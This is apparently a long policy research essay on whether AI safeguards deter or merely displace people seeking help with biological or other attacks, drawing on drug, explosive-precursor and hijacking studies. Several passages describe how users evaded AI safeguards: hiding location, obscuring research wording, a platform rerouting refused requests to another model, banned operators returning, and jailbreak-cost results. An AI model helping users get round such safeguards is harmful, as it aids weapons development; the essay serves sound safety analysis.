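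American police continue to arrest people for possessing ricin, even though it is on the select agent list and people who make it as a weapon face long prison sentences. The law also threatens severe punishment for plague offenses, but it can keep plague bacteria out of reach, whereas ricin comes from a common plant. If fear of prison were the main reason plague cases have become rare, ricin cases should have become rare too. This is only weak evidence that the difficulty of getting plague matters more than the penalty for having it, because ricin may appeal to more people, such as those who want to poison one enemy.

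Harris himself was not easily discouraged. In 1998, while he was still on probation, the FBI arrested him in Nevada on suspicion of possessing anthrax. The material turned out to be a harmless vaccine strain. Aum had also ended up with a vaccine strain after avoiding the culture collection.

The effect on insiders is harder to assess. Henkel and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reviewed 727 reports of theft, loss or release of select agents between 2004 and 2010 and found no confirmed theft. Vetting may have kept out some dangerous people, and others may have held back because they knew the FBI had their names. But so few laboratory workers want to steal a pathogen that thefts would probably be rare under almost any rules. Small thefts are also hard to notice. If the FBI was right about Bruce Ivins, he took anthrax from his own laboratory and nobody reported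 it missing.

The list also leaves out some things that could hurt people, including the bacterium the Rajneeshees used to poison salad bars in Oregon.

Researchers can still only guess how many dangerous people the rules deterred, but they have been able to measure the burden on legitimate scientists. Dias and colleagues (2010) studied American research on anthrax and Ebola virus before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002, and found that the number of papers per million dollars of funding fell by a factor of two to five. Scientists giving up doesn't explain the whole drop if, as is possible, part of it came from a large increase in funding and the cost of building secure laboratories.

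### Buying the ingredients of a bomb

Bombings are much more common than biological attacks, so there should be more evidence about the effects of controls on bomb ingredients. Many of these ingredients are chemicals with everyday uses in farming or cleaning. *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks by Restricting Access to Explosive Precursor Chemicals* (2018), a US National Academies report, compares several ways to restrict them, from voluntary measures by shops to a ban on selling to private buyers, and describes retail sales as a gap in American rules. The comparison is qualitative, and the report does not estimate how many attacks any of these measures would prevent or how many people would drop a plan because of them.

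The EU has gone further. Regulation 2019/1148, which replaced weaker rules from 2013, bars members of the public from buying the most dangerous chemicals above certain strengths unless they have a licence, which some countries issue. Sellers must check the buyer's identity and intended use, keep records for at least 18 months, and report suspicious transactions to a national contact point within 24 hours. RAND considers the regulation a close model for synthesis screening, since in both cases nearly all customers are harmless and sellers have to spot the few who aren't.

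Those reports are the closest thing to a count of attempts, which DNA companies don't have. In 2017 the European Commission reviewed the 2013 rules and concluded that they had helped. Sellers were reporting more suspicious purchases, and fewer of the chemicals were on the market, partly because some businesses had voluntarily stopped selling them.

The rise in reports might mean that more people were trying to buy the chemicals for bombs, but it is more likely that more shop assistants knew what to look for and whom to call. Reports can rise even when attempts fall. Suppose 50 people with bad intentions try to buy the chemicals each year and staff report 10% of them, which makes five reports. If new rules scare off 20 of those people and training raises the reporting rate to 50%, attempts fall by 40% but reports triple to 15.

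RAND says that evaluations of the earlier measures found that knowledge of the rules varied along the supply chain, enforcement differed between countries, and online and cross-border sales caused problems. The rules are unlikely to deter a buyer if the seller doesn't know about them.

In 2015 a customer gave a false name to buy an unusually large amount of a restricted chemical at a German shop, and staff reported the purchase. Police searched a home near Frankfurt and found a pipe bomb, and the authorities cancelled a cycle race that they feared was the target. A court later convicted a man of weapons and explosives offences but did not find that he had planned a terrorist attack. The shop's report helped police catch him, but the identity check had not deterred him from buying the chemical.

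Anders Behring Breivik bought the ingredients for his 2011 bomb before the EU rules existed, but he was already worried about attracting attention. He set up a farming company so that an order for several tonnes of fertiliser would look normal. Norway's security service had received his name on a list of people who had bought chemicals from a Polish web shop, but it did not follow this up before the attack. Like the buyer in Germany, Breivik disguised himself because he might get caught. This kind of restrictive deterrence takes up some of the attacker's time but doesn't prevent the attack unless someone sees through the disguise.

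### When a drug ingredient ran short

Drug enforcement provides much better measurements, because many people use illegal drugs every week, and hospitals and police record the consequences. In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two companies that supplied more than half of the chemicals American producers used to make methamphetamine. The economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia studied what happened next in California in *The War on Drugs* (2009).

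The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines dropped by 50%, and admissions for treatment dropped by 35%. Methamphetamine use among people who were arrested declined by 55%.

The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were approaching their old levels within 18 months. Dobkin and Nicosia also found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime, even while the drug was scarce.

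The operation did not raise an ordinary user's risk of arrest, so deterrence by punishment cannot explain why use fell. Some users could presumably have paid the higher price but decided that the drug wasn't worth it. For them, c in the inequality went up, which makes this a mild form of deterrence by denial. If the experience had put them off for good, use would have stayed low after the price came back down. Use did recover more slowly than the price, but the drug also remained weaker for months, so the delay may reflect a worse product rather than lingering discouragement.

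Drug users are an imperfect comparison for would-be attackers. Many drug users are addicted, and an industry makes money by finding them a new supply. No such industry exists to restore a bioterrorist's access to a chatbot, though people who sell jailbreaks come close. A shortage does not by itself change what anyone wants, but a delay helps more against an attacker than against a drug market, because the police may find him or he may lose interest in the meantime.

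Later American laws came closer to an identity check. In the mid-2000s, states and then the federal government moved cold medicines containing a methamphetamine ingredient behind the counter, limited how much each customer could buy, and made buyers show identification and sign a log. Dobkin, Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg (2014) used the different timing of the state laws to estimate their effects, and found that the rules cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by about 36%, with no detectable change in consumption of the drug. Large producers, many of them in Mexico, apparently replaced the lost supply.

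Some of the people who closed their home laboratories may have been afraid to put their names in a log. Others could no longer buy enough, or found it simpler to buy the finished drug. States tended to introduce the restrictions together, so nobody can say how much of the 36% came from each. If a few states had introduced the log without the quantity limits, their results would have helped separate the effects.

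### How well each case isolates deterrence

From the most useful to the least, the evidence ranks roughly like this.

| Evidence | What happened | How well it isolates deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Aum and the culture collection | The cult avoided a traceable order | Members gave fear as the reason, but this is one case, and they found another source |
| Cold medicine rules | Home laboratories fell by 36% | A good comparison between states, but it mixes identity checks with limits on quantity |
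| The 1995 methamphetamine shortage | Use fell by about half, then recovered | The best measurement, but almost entirely of denial |
| EU rules on bomb ingredients | Sellers reported more suspicious purchases | More reports could go with more attempts or fewer |
| Select agent rules | Purchases like Harris's seem to have stopped | Too few cases before or after, and no count of refusals |
| Synthesis screening | Nobody knows how many malicious orders there were | No evidence either way |

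No published study has measured whether synthesis screening or the select agent rules deter anyone. No evaluation of Regulation 2019/1148 has separated buyers who gave up from those who were refused a sale or went elsewhere. Researchers have come closer to measuring deterrence with ordinary crime, for example by studying tracking devices hidden in some cars. These devices don't stop a thief from driving off, so they can prevent a theft only if he worries about them beforehand or is already in jail.

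## What has been seen among users of AI systems?

An AI company can see what a person does after a refusal, something a shop or DNA supplier can rarely do. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish some of what they find. They describe people whom safeguards blocked, slowed or caught, but nobody who clearly gave up.

### Five biology cases at Anthropic

In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic knew of no other private company that had published such evidence.

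| Research | How the user reached Claude | How far safeguards got in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus more harmful | A platform that hid where its users were | The classifier blocked the requests |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | American servers and an anonymous email address | The researcher got help only from two of Anthropic's weakest models |
| How poxviruses escape the immune system | A reseller with more than a dozen customers | Not at all: Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
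| Developing drugs from animal venoms | An account in a country that Anthropic does not serve | Hardly at all |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | An account in a country that Anthropic does not serve | Hardly at all |

The venom and toxin projects went ahead because Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep known weapons of mass destruction away from novices, and these researchers were working on new molecules that might become either medicines or poisons.

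Anthropic says that the people involved are working scientists and that it does "not assert that they intended harm". Research on how a virus becomes more dangerous can also help people prepare a vaccine. The work on the mosquito-borne virus worried Anthropic partly because it was due to take place at a military institute, but Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said he did not know whether anyone meant to turn it into a weapon. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz also quotes Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who read the report before its release and called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Weber may be right, but the published evidence doesn't establish that these users were developing weapons for a state.

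The cases are therefore evidence about how scientists with sensitive projects respond to safeguards, but they may not show how attackers respond. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Deterred, displaced or neither

All these users hid who or where they were. Anthropic does not offer Claude in their countries, so anyone there has to hide their location to use it for any purpose. Hiding shows that these users wanted to keep their access, but it is not evidence that biological monitoring frightened them.

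Some users also obscured what they were working on. Documents about the mosquito-borne virus described the planned changes as removing functions rather than adding them, and the toxin researcher told Claude to keep descriptions vague in progress reports. Anthropic treats both as attempts to evade its safeguards. If so, this is a kind of restrictive deterrence, since the scientists continued their work more cautiously. But grant officials and colleagues would also read these documents, and the toxin researcher revealed enough for Anthropic to use his case as an example of users inadvertently disclosing secrets. He may have been hiding the work from the officials and colleagues without thinking about Anthropic.

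The clearest evidence of displacement comes from the platform behind the blocked requests. It served dozens of life scientists, and its developers described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to Claude's blocking. To satisfy them, the developers added a fallback to a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse, and the scientists may never have noticed the switch. The developers later wrote a test that failed if any sensitive request reached Claude.

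After that switch, Anthropic's logs would show blocked requests from the platform dwindling, just as they would if the scientists had given up. Anthropic learned of the switch because the developers had used Claude to write much of the code.

The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, all with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. According to Anthropic, the classifiers on its stronger models forced researchers like this one to use weaker ones, and the help he got was mostly clerical work on data and study plans. That would be useful displacement within one company's products, because he got less help than a stronger model could have given. However, Anthropic describes no blocked attempts by this researcher on a stronger model. He might have been refused, or he might have heard about the classifiers and not tried, which would be deterrence by denial.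 He might also have chosen the weaker models for their price. When Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, he moved to another weak model, which is slightly more consistent with avoiding the classifiers than with habit, but isn't conclusive. Whatever his reason for using weaker models, he continued the research.

In May 2026 Anthropic banned every account it could link to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed other AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days, and within weeks he was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. The virus research was still advancing, with Claude helping to edit the results. The ban did not deter the operator or displace him for long. He had to spend some time and money to return, and his paying customers gave him a reason to do so.

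Refusals did not discourage a group of weapons engineers in Yemen either. Anthropic says that its safeguards blocked many but not all of their requests, and that they returned to Claude within hours of a failed rocket test to find out what had gone wrong.

These are poor results for deterrence, but the users were among the people least likely to be deterred. Most of the scientists apparently had their government's support, so they had little reason to fear the local police, and a banned account was about the worst that Anthropic could do to them. The former biology student has no institute to support him and no reseller to deal with the refusals he gets. Anthropic regards open talk of causing harm as a sign that a user is not very sophisticated. It expects its safeguards to stop such users, but none of the five cases involved one.

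### Novices who hardly mentioned safeguards

The biosecurity group SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, gave 57 people with little or no laboratory experience difficult biology problems to solve on a computer (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Ten had backgrounds such as English or film, and the other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program. Some worked with the leading models of mid-2025 and some with only the internet. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and over 17% with AI. Chan and colleagues cite this study for a fourfold gain in accuracy.

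In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants wrote a paragraph of notes after each task, and an AI model later searched the notes for complaints about refusals or filters. It found such complaints from 10.4% of participants. Zhang and colleagues write in their summary that the other 89.6% "reported little difficulty" getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, but these were just the participants in whose notes the model found no such complaints. The suggested questions for the notes asked when people had felt stuck and when the AI had been unhelpful or frustrating, but none of them mentioned safeguards.

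A participant who was refused twice, switched to another model and forgot about it would therefore be counted as having little difficulty. The lack of complaints is still some evidence that filters did not seriously hinder most participants, because someone stopped for hours would probably have complained when asked what was frustrating. A fairer summary is that about nine in ten mentioned no trouble. The percentages also match 8 complaints out of 77, but the study had only 57 participants, so the analysis may have counted some people more than once.

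There are other reasons to be cautious about the figure. Many of the problems concerned ordinary laboratory technique, which safeguards are not meant to block. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the model that Anthropic had released under stricter protections. Some models also refused firmly. When the researchers gave four models their longest virology task without a human user, two refused most or all of it, though a participant could get around that by choosing a different model in the same tool.

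The study is useful evidence that safeguards in mid-2025 were a weak technical barrier to this kind of work. It provides almost no evidence about deterrence, because the participants' situation was unlike that of the biology student, who would be alone, unpaid and possibly frightened. The researchers had asked participants to put these questions to the models and paid them $28 or $50 an hour, and participants faced no risk of arrest. In terms of the inequality, q was zero, and the effort of trying, c, was effectively negative because every extra hour brought more pay.

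The result could still affect deterrence if people hear about it. Someone who reads that nine in ten novices had little difficulty will raise his estimate of success, s, even though most of those novices just didn't mention difficulty.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that refusals may send determined users elsewhere, and that plausible but wrong answers might be "a stronger deterrent". Their experiment did not compare refusals with wrong answers. As with throttling, a false answer that the user believes would make him fail without deterring him.

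### Bans and calls to the police

The main consequences a company can impose for deterrence by punishment are bans and police reports. Anthropic says it bans accounts that break its rules and shares information with the authorities where appropriate. It also says it would report anyone who made it obvious that they intended to cause biological harm.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains the company's procedure for handling violence in general. Automated systems flag conversations, and trained staff read them in context. If they find a serious violation, OpenAI closes the account, may close the user's other accounts, and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. It notifies the police when a conversation indicates an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others, but it does not report most bans.

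The word "imminent" suits a threat to shoot someone on Friday but fits a biological plot badly. Such a plot takes months, and the student would need a chatbot most early on, when he is nowhere near an attack. OpenAI says its criteria are flexible and that a user need not state a target, means and time. But if reviewers applied the word strictly, the student could spend weeks asking basic questions and risk losing only his account.

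A ChatGPT ban, with no other consequence, did not stop one user from later committing a mass shooting in Canada. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, over possible violent intentions. Staff reviewed the account and banned it. They considered telling the police but decided against it, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar shot dead eight people, including six children, and then killed herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 others were injured.

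O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, explained the decision in a letter to the Canadian government two weeks later, saying staff had not seen "credible and imminent planning" in June. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who came back, but the company discovered the attacker's second account only after the police released her name.

The ban did not stop her from using ChatGPT or from attacking. No one can know whether it made her more careful about what she typed. A ban without a police visit might weaken deterrence, because someone who loses an account, opens another and hears nothing more has good reason to think the company won't call anyone.

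O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it found the account now. The company had brought in mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts and loosened its referral criteria, though she dated these changes to "several months" before the letter, which probably puts them before the shooting. After the shooting, OpenAI promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

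Canadian ministers wanted more from OpenAI, and the justice minister threatened legislation, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that in March the AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked the company to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether the police should see it. By April Canada's AI safety institute had access to OpenAI's protocols and was writing a report on them, according to the Canadian news site meadowlakeNOW (2026). The law professor Michael Geist objected to the general direction, arguing in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) that companies should disclose more about how they handle such cases instead of sending more of them to the police.

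On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not say which countries were involved, how many referrals led to arrests, or how many conversations they came from. OpenAI also did not say whether any of the referrals concerned biology. Even a rise in referrals would be hard to interpret, because looser criteria produce more referrals from the same conversations.

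The risk of being noticed may be lower than the announcements suggest. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the millions of messages it had to search.

### People who typed out their plans

Several recent court cases involve people who told a chatbot about violence they were planning, apparently without worrying that anyone might read it. None of these cases involves an epidemic, but they show that people with a great deal to lose can disclose such plans despite a published policy on reporting users to the police.

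In the spring of 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida used ChatGPT to talk about a breakup. His messages turned into detailed plans to kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. ifeng's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of American reporting, says that OpenAI told the FBI and that the local police arrested him in May. He faced up to 25 years in prison, but in August he pleaded guilty to three charges in exchange for eight years' probation and no prison sentence.

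He may have been the first person arrested because an AI company reported him, according to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026). If so, he had no earlier case to learn from. He was also generally reckless, sending his former girlfriend threatening texts that she saved. His behaviour is therefore weak evidence about people who plan carefully.

Police in Brazil arrested a 36-year-old farmer and accused him of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss murdering his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. Rijo reports that OpenAI passed the information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet. He denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that investigators received only the farmer's messages and not ChatGPT's replies.

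The lawsuit over an alleged poisoning plot in North Carolina may be the most informative case on deterrence. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, which appears to describe the same suit, says that ChatGPT allegedly gave the woman a "personalized plan" for killing her husband and getting away with it. If that is true, she cared about punishment but did not expect her conversations with the chatbot to be used as evidence against her.

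These cases cannot show how common such openness is, because people who decided not to type anything don't appear in such court cases. Huxiu warns that users who fear monitoring may censor themselves and so hide a danger that someone could have dealt with. The Florida man's messages gave the police a chance to check on the woman. Had he been more afraid of OpenAI, he might have typed nothing and still gone to her gym with a gun.

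### Why a low count proves little

A low number of detected attempts is not enough for an AI company to credit its safeguards with scaring people off. If a company detected only five serious attempts to misuse biology in a year, for example, that count could come from four very different situations, illustrated here with invented numbers.

| Situation | Want help | Give up | Use something else | Ask this company | Detected |
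|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly anyone is interested | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Safeguards deter most people | 100 | 90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Safeguards displace most people | 100 | 0 | 90 | 10 | 5 |
| Monitoring is poor | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 5 |

The remaining danger differs greatly between the rows. Where safeguards deter most people, ten are still trying. Where safeguards displace most people, a hundred are still trying, and this company can see only ten of them. Where monitoring is poor, 95 people are using the company's own model unnoticed. The number five does not distinguish these situations.

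A low count of detected attempts is only weak evidence of deterrence, because biological attackers are so rare that we would expect a low count either way. Suppose a company would face an average of two serious attempts a year if its safeguards deterred nobody, and it detects half of all attempts. It would then detect an average of one a year, and about 37% of years would pass with no detections. If safeguards halved the number of attempts, that share would rise to about 61%. Such a year is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely with deterrence as without it. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should raise their probability of deterrence from 50% to about 62%. A year without detections would be equally strong evidence that half of the attackers had gone to another company.

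None of the five biology cases in Anthropic's report involved Claude Fable, the model family to which the company had given its strictest biological safeguards for general users. The scientists may have known about those safeguards and stayed away, but there are other possible explanations. They may have tried Fable, been refused and left too little evidence for a case study, or their reseller may have sent their requests elsewhere. Some may also have misused Fable without anyone noticing.

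High counts of reported misuse are also hard to interpret. OpenAI made 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to the American clearinghouse for such cases in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. The count may be high because many people were not deterred, because automated detection flags a lot of material, or both. It does not show how many more people would have attempted such misuse if OpenAI reported nobody.

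### Data that could show deterrence

A company could learn more by comparing attempts before and after a change that users can see. Suppose it starts telling users in some countries that it reports serious threats to the police, and changes nothing else. If dangerous requests fall from 400 a month to 300 in those countries, and from 400 to 380 in similar countries without the notice, the notice probably accounts for about 80 of the 100 fewer requests, or 21% of the 380 expected without it.

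The comparison works only if the company measures both periods in the same way. Developers often update their classifiers, and a new one might flag twice as many conversations as the old one. The company can avoid this problem by keeping one fixed classifier for research and running it on conversations from both periods. It would also help to look at changes that users cannot see. If dangerous requests drop as much after the company quietly improves a hidden monitor as after a change users can see, something other than deterrence is probably causing the drop.

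Another useful measure is how many people stop after a first warning. If 600 of 1,000 people never ask again after their first refusal, the company still needs to know how many would have stopped anyway, as 27% did in Prichard's 2021 trial. A company that does not want to randomise its messages could use its classifier's threshold instead. Suppose the classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 and the company blocks everything from 80 up. People whose requests score 79 are much like those whose requests score 81, but only the second group gets a refusal. If 40% of the people just below the line raise a dangerous subject again in the following month, compared with 25% of those just above it, the refusal probably deterred about 15 in every 100.

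That comparison has a weakness, because people below the line got an answer, which may satisfy them or lead them to ask more. Counting only new dangerous subjects that people raise at least a week later would reduce this problem. As with randomised messages, few people near the line would have serious plans.

Companies could also publish how many banned users return, how soon, and whether they ask about the same things. The published rate would be too low, since a company counts only the returns it detects, and OpenAI missed Van Rootselaar's second account until the police named her. But a large difference in return rates between people who were only banned and people who also heard from the police would be good evidence that police contact affects whether people return.

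A company would have to interview some of the people it banned, or match accounts with its competitors, to find out how many people had moved to another company's chatbot. Few users would want their accounts matched in this way.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, though Rijo notes that it has not listed the figures it will include. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. In late October, two-thirds of the way through that period, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and could end a chat with someone who keeps fixating on hurting another person. If the report gives monthly counts, readers could roughly compare the months before and after. But ending a chat both blocks and warns the user, so a fall in violent conversations would not show whether the block or the warning had caused it.

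## Do people who are put off one AI model turn to another?

Anyone who gives up on one chatbot can open another in seconds. Putting people off one company's model lowers the total risk only if they don't use an alternative, or if the alternative helps them less.

### The arithmetic of displacement

Take the people whom a safeguard has put off one model. Let d be the share of them who go elsewhere, and let r be their chance of success there divided by the chance they would have had with the first model. (Both letters had other meanings in the earlier arithmetic.) If 100 people would each have had a 1% chance of success, we should have expected one successful attack. After displacement, 100 × d people each have a chance of r × 1%, so we should expect d × r attacks. The danger from this group has therefore fallen by

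1 − d·r

If 60% of the people put off by one AI model move to another that gives them only 30% of their original chance of success, the danger from them falls by 1 − 0.6 × 0.3, or 82%. If 90% move to a model that gives them 95% of their original chance, the danger falls by only 14.5%. The safeguard puts off the same people in both cases, but it reduces the danger more than five times as much in the first.

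Deterrence can also do harm, because r may be greater than 1. r compares people's chance of success with the alternative to their chance with the first model, despite its safeguards. The better those safeguards are at blocking and catching people, the higher r is, and the more harm deterrence can do. Suppose the former biology student would have a 2% chance of success with a model that refuses most of his questions and might report him, and a 3% chance with an equally capable model that nobody monitors. Then r is 1.5. If 80% of people like him switch and the rest give up, the danger from them rises by 20% (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2).

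The formula also treats the people who move as typical, which may be badly wrong. Suppose a safeguard puts off 10 skilled people, each with a 10% chance of success, and 90 unskilled people, each with a 0.1% chance. Twenty of the 100 find an equally good alternative, including all 10 skilled people. With d at 0.2 and r at 1, the formula gives a reduction of 80%, but the expected number of attacks falls only from 1.09 to 1.01, or about 7%.

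### How the leading models compare

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that an attacker whom one model refuses is "unlikely to give up and walk away" and will probably try several models. If so, d is high. FAR.AI tested models and did not study attackers, so its claim about attackers is an assumption, but the tests are useful evidence about r.

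In the summer of 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tried 1,500 jailbreaks on flagship models from four companies (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a subject. They estimated how much an attacker with the same tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak by random search.

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyberattacks |
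|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | Over $14,200 | $102 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Over $14,200 | $307 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

"Over $14,200" means the random search found no universal jailbreak, and an attacker would probably have to spend at least that much to find one, if one exists. In biology, the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. FAR.AI emphasises in its announcement that Grok and Gemini were each jailbroken for under $300, but those figures, $58 and $278, combine all the subjects.

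A person who moved from one of these models to another would therefore have gained little help with a pathogen. Timm and colleagues also asked each of the four models 72 dangerous biology questions, ten times each, without any jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer to one question, and the other three models gave none. Someone who retyped his question on a rival's website would almost always have been refused there too.

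The company with the weakest safeguards can also catch up quickly. An expert on the team assembled 500 of the jailbreaks by hand. Ten were universal for biology on the older Grok 4.3, but none were universal on Grok 4.5.

The biology results may still overstate how well the models resist jailbreaks. The automated scoring missed a third of the biology answers that human reviewers counted as successful jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which they consider more powerful but more expensive. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's testing with leading AI companies, Davies reports that the team eventually broke every frontier model it tried, though safety improvements had made the attacks significantly harder. The FAR.AI team did not check whether the answers were accurate enough to help an attacker.

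Searching for a weaker model gives the student more chances to be caught. If he makes ten requests at each of four companies, and each request has an independent 2% chance of detection, the chance that at least one company notices him is about 55%.

### A different weapon

The table's other columns matter because a person who can't get help with a virus may ask about something else. Aum Shinrikyo turned to chemistry when its biological weapons failed. In late 2026, someone who made the same switch might find a model with much weaker defences.

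This kind of displacement can still save many lives. Suppose a man has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting an epidemic that would kill a million people, or 100 expected deaths. If a safeguard leads him to build a bomb instead, with a 50% chance of killing 20 people, the expected deaths fall to 10. Measured in deaths, r is 0.1, so the danger falls by 90% even if everyone switches. These figures are invented, and r would be much higher for someone who had been planning to poison one person.

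### Models that anyone can download

All four models in FAR.AI's comparison are closed, meaning they run only on their companies' computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that people can remove the safeguards more easily from an open-weight model, and that the developer cannot take back a release.

Many open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a test of how models respond to dangerous biology questions, the most cautious model refused almost all of them, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, found that low-skill attackers could defeat the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, 98% to 100% of the time in every subject tested, including biology. In September 2026, researchers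 got bioweapons advice from Kimi, Moonshot AI's chatbot, according to *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026).

For open-weight models, then, r depends mostly on how much biological knowledge they contain. In general ability, they are only months behind the best closed models. *Open-weight models*, a running collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts the average lag at four months in the first part of 2026. In cyberattacks, the lag was six to seven months in October. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives a range of 6 to 12 months, and cautions that it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add beyond closed ones.

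In biology, the gap between open-weight and closed models has sometimes been small. In August 2025 OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Leading Chinese open-weight models did about as well. The difference was clearer on longer tasks. *BioAgent Bench* (2026), which tested AI agents on analysing biological data, found that the strongest open-weight models often produced a workable plan but were more erratic than closed models and more often failed to deliver the final result.

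Nobody seems to have published biology scores for the best open-weight models of late 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government assessment of Moonshot's newest model, is about cyberattacks. But a closed model's score allows a rough estimate. In April 2026 SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-5.5, with its biological content filter off, on 322 questions about practical virology. It scored 52%, higher than any of the human experts who had taken the test. If open-weight models trail closed models by four to seven months in biology as well, the best of them reached that level between August and November.

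The best open-weight models can probably already answer difficult written questions about laboratory virology better than most virologists. That doesn't mean a novice using one could make a virus. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices had the leading models of mid-2025, and very few finished the work. Today's open-weight models have almost certainly overtaken those models.

Using a downloaded model also takes more effort than opening a website, and the largest ones need expensive hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best models from up to a year earlier. For the student at home, the lag behind the best models may therefore be closer to a year than to four months.

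### Hijackers and hostage-takers

The tests of AI models provide some evidence about r but none about d, the share of people who go elsewhere. Research on other crimes has measured this displacement, and airport security is the best-known case.

Between 1968 and 1972 there were 124 hijackings and attempted hijackings of American airliners. From 5 January 1973 every American airline had to search passengers and their hand luggage for weapons, and over the next three years and nine months there were only 11. Landes (1978) estimated in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976* that there would have been between 52 and 71 if the searches had not begun and the chance of capture had stayed at its 1972 level. He attributed slightly more than half of the difference to the searches and the rest to a higher chance of capture once a hijacking was under way, which rose partly because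 Cuba had agreed to punish hijackers or send them back.

Landes found that the chance of capture had a large effect on the number of American hijackings, even after he added foreign hijackings to his statistical model. He added them to test the objection that hijacking was a fad that was ending anyway, since hijackings outside the United States fell at about the same time, from 174 in the peak years to 56 afterwards.

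But Landes counted only hijackings, so he could not see what would-be hijackers did instead. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, analysed several kinds of terrorist attack together over two decades. They confirmed that metal detectors reduced hijackings, but found that other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Stronger defences at American embassies similarly reduced attacks on the buildings but increased assassinations.

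The two studies are consistent if hijackers had different aims. In 1969, 96% of the hijackers in Landes's data were trying to reach Cuba, many of them for the free transport. Once airports had metal detectors, such a person had few good substitutes for hijacking. A terrorist group that wanted hostages could take them somewhere other than a plane.

The most important detail for AI may be that the searches covered every American airline. If only one airline had searched its passengers, a hijacker could have bought a ticket from another. Similarly, if only one AI company adds safeguards, someone put off by them can use another company's model. An open-weight model is like an airline with no gate where passengers could be searched.

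### Hidden transmitters in cars

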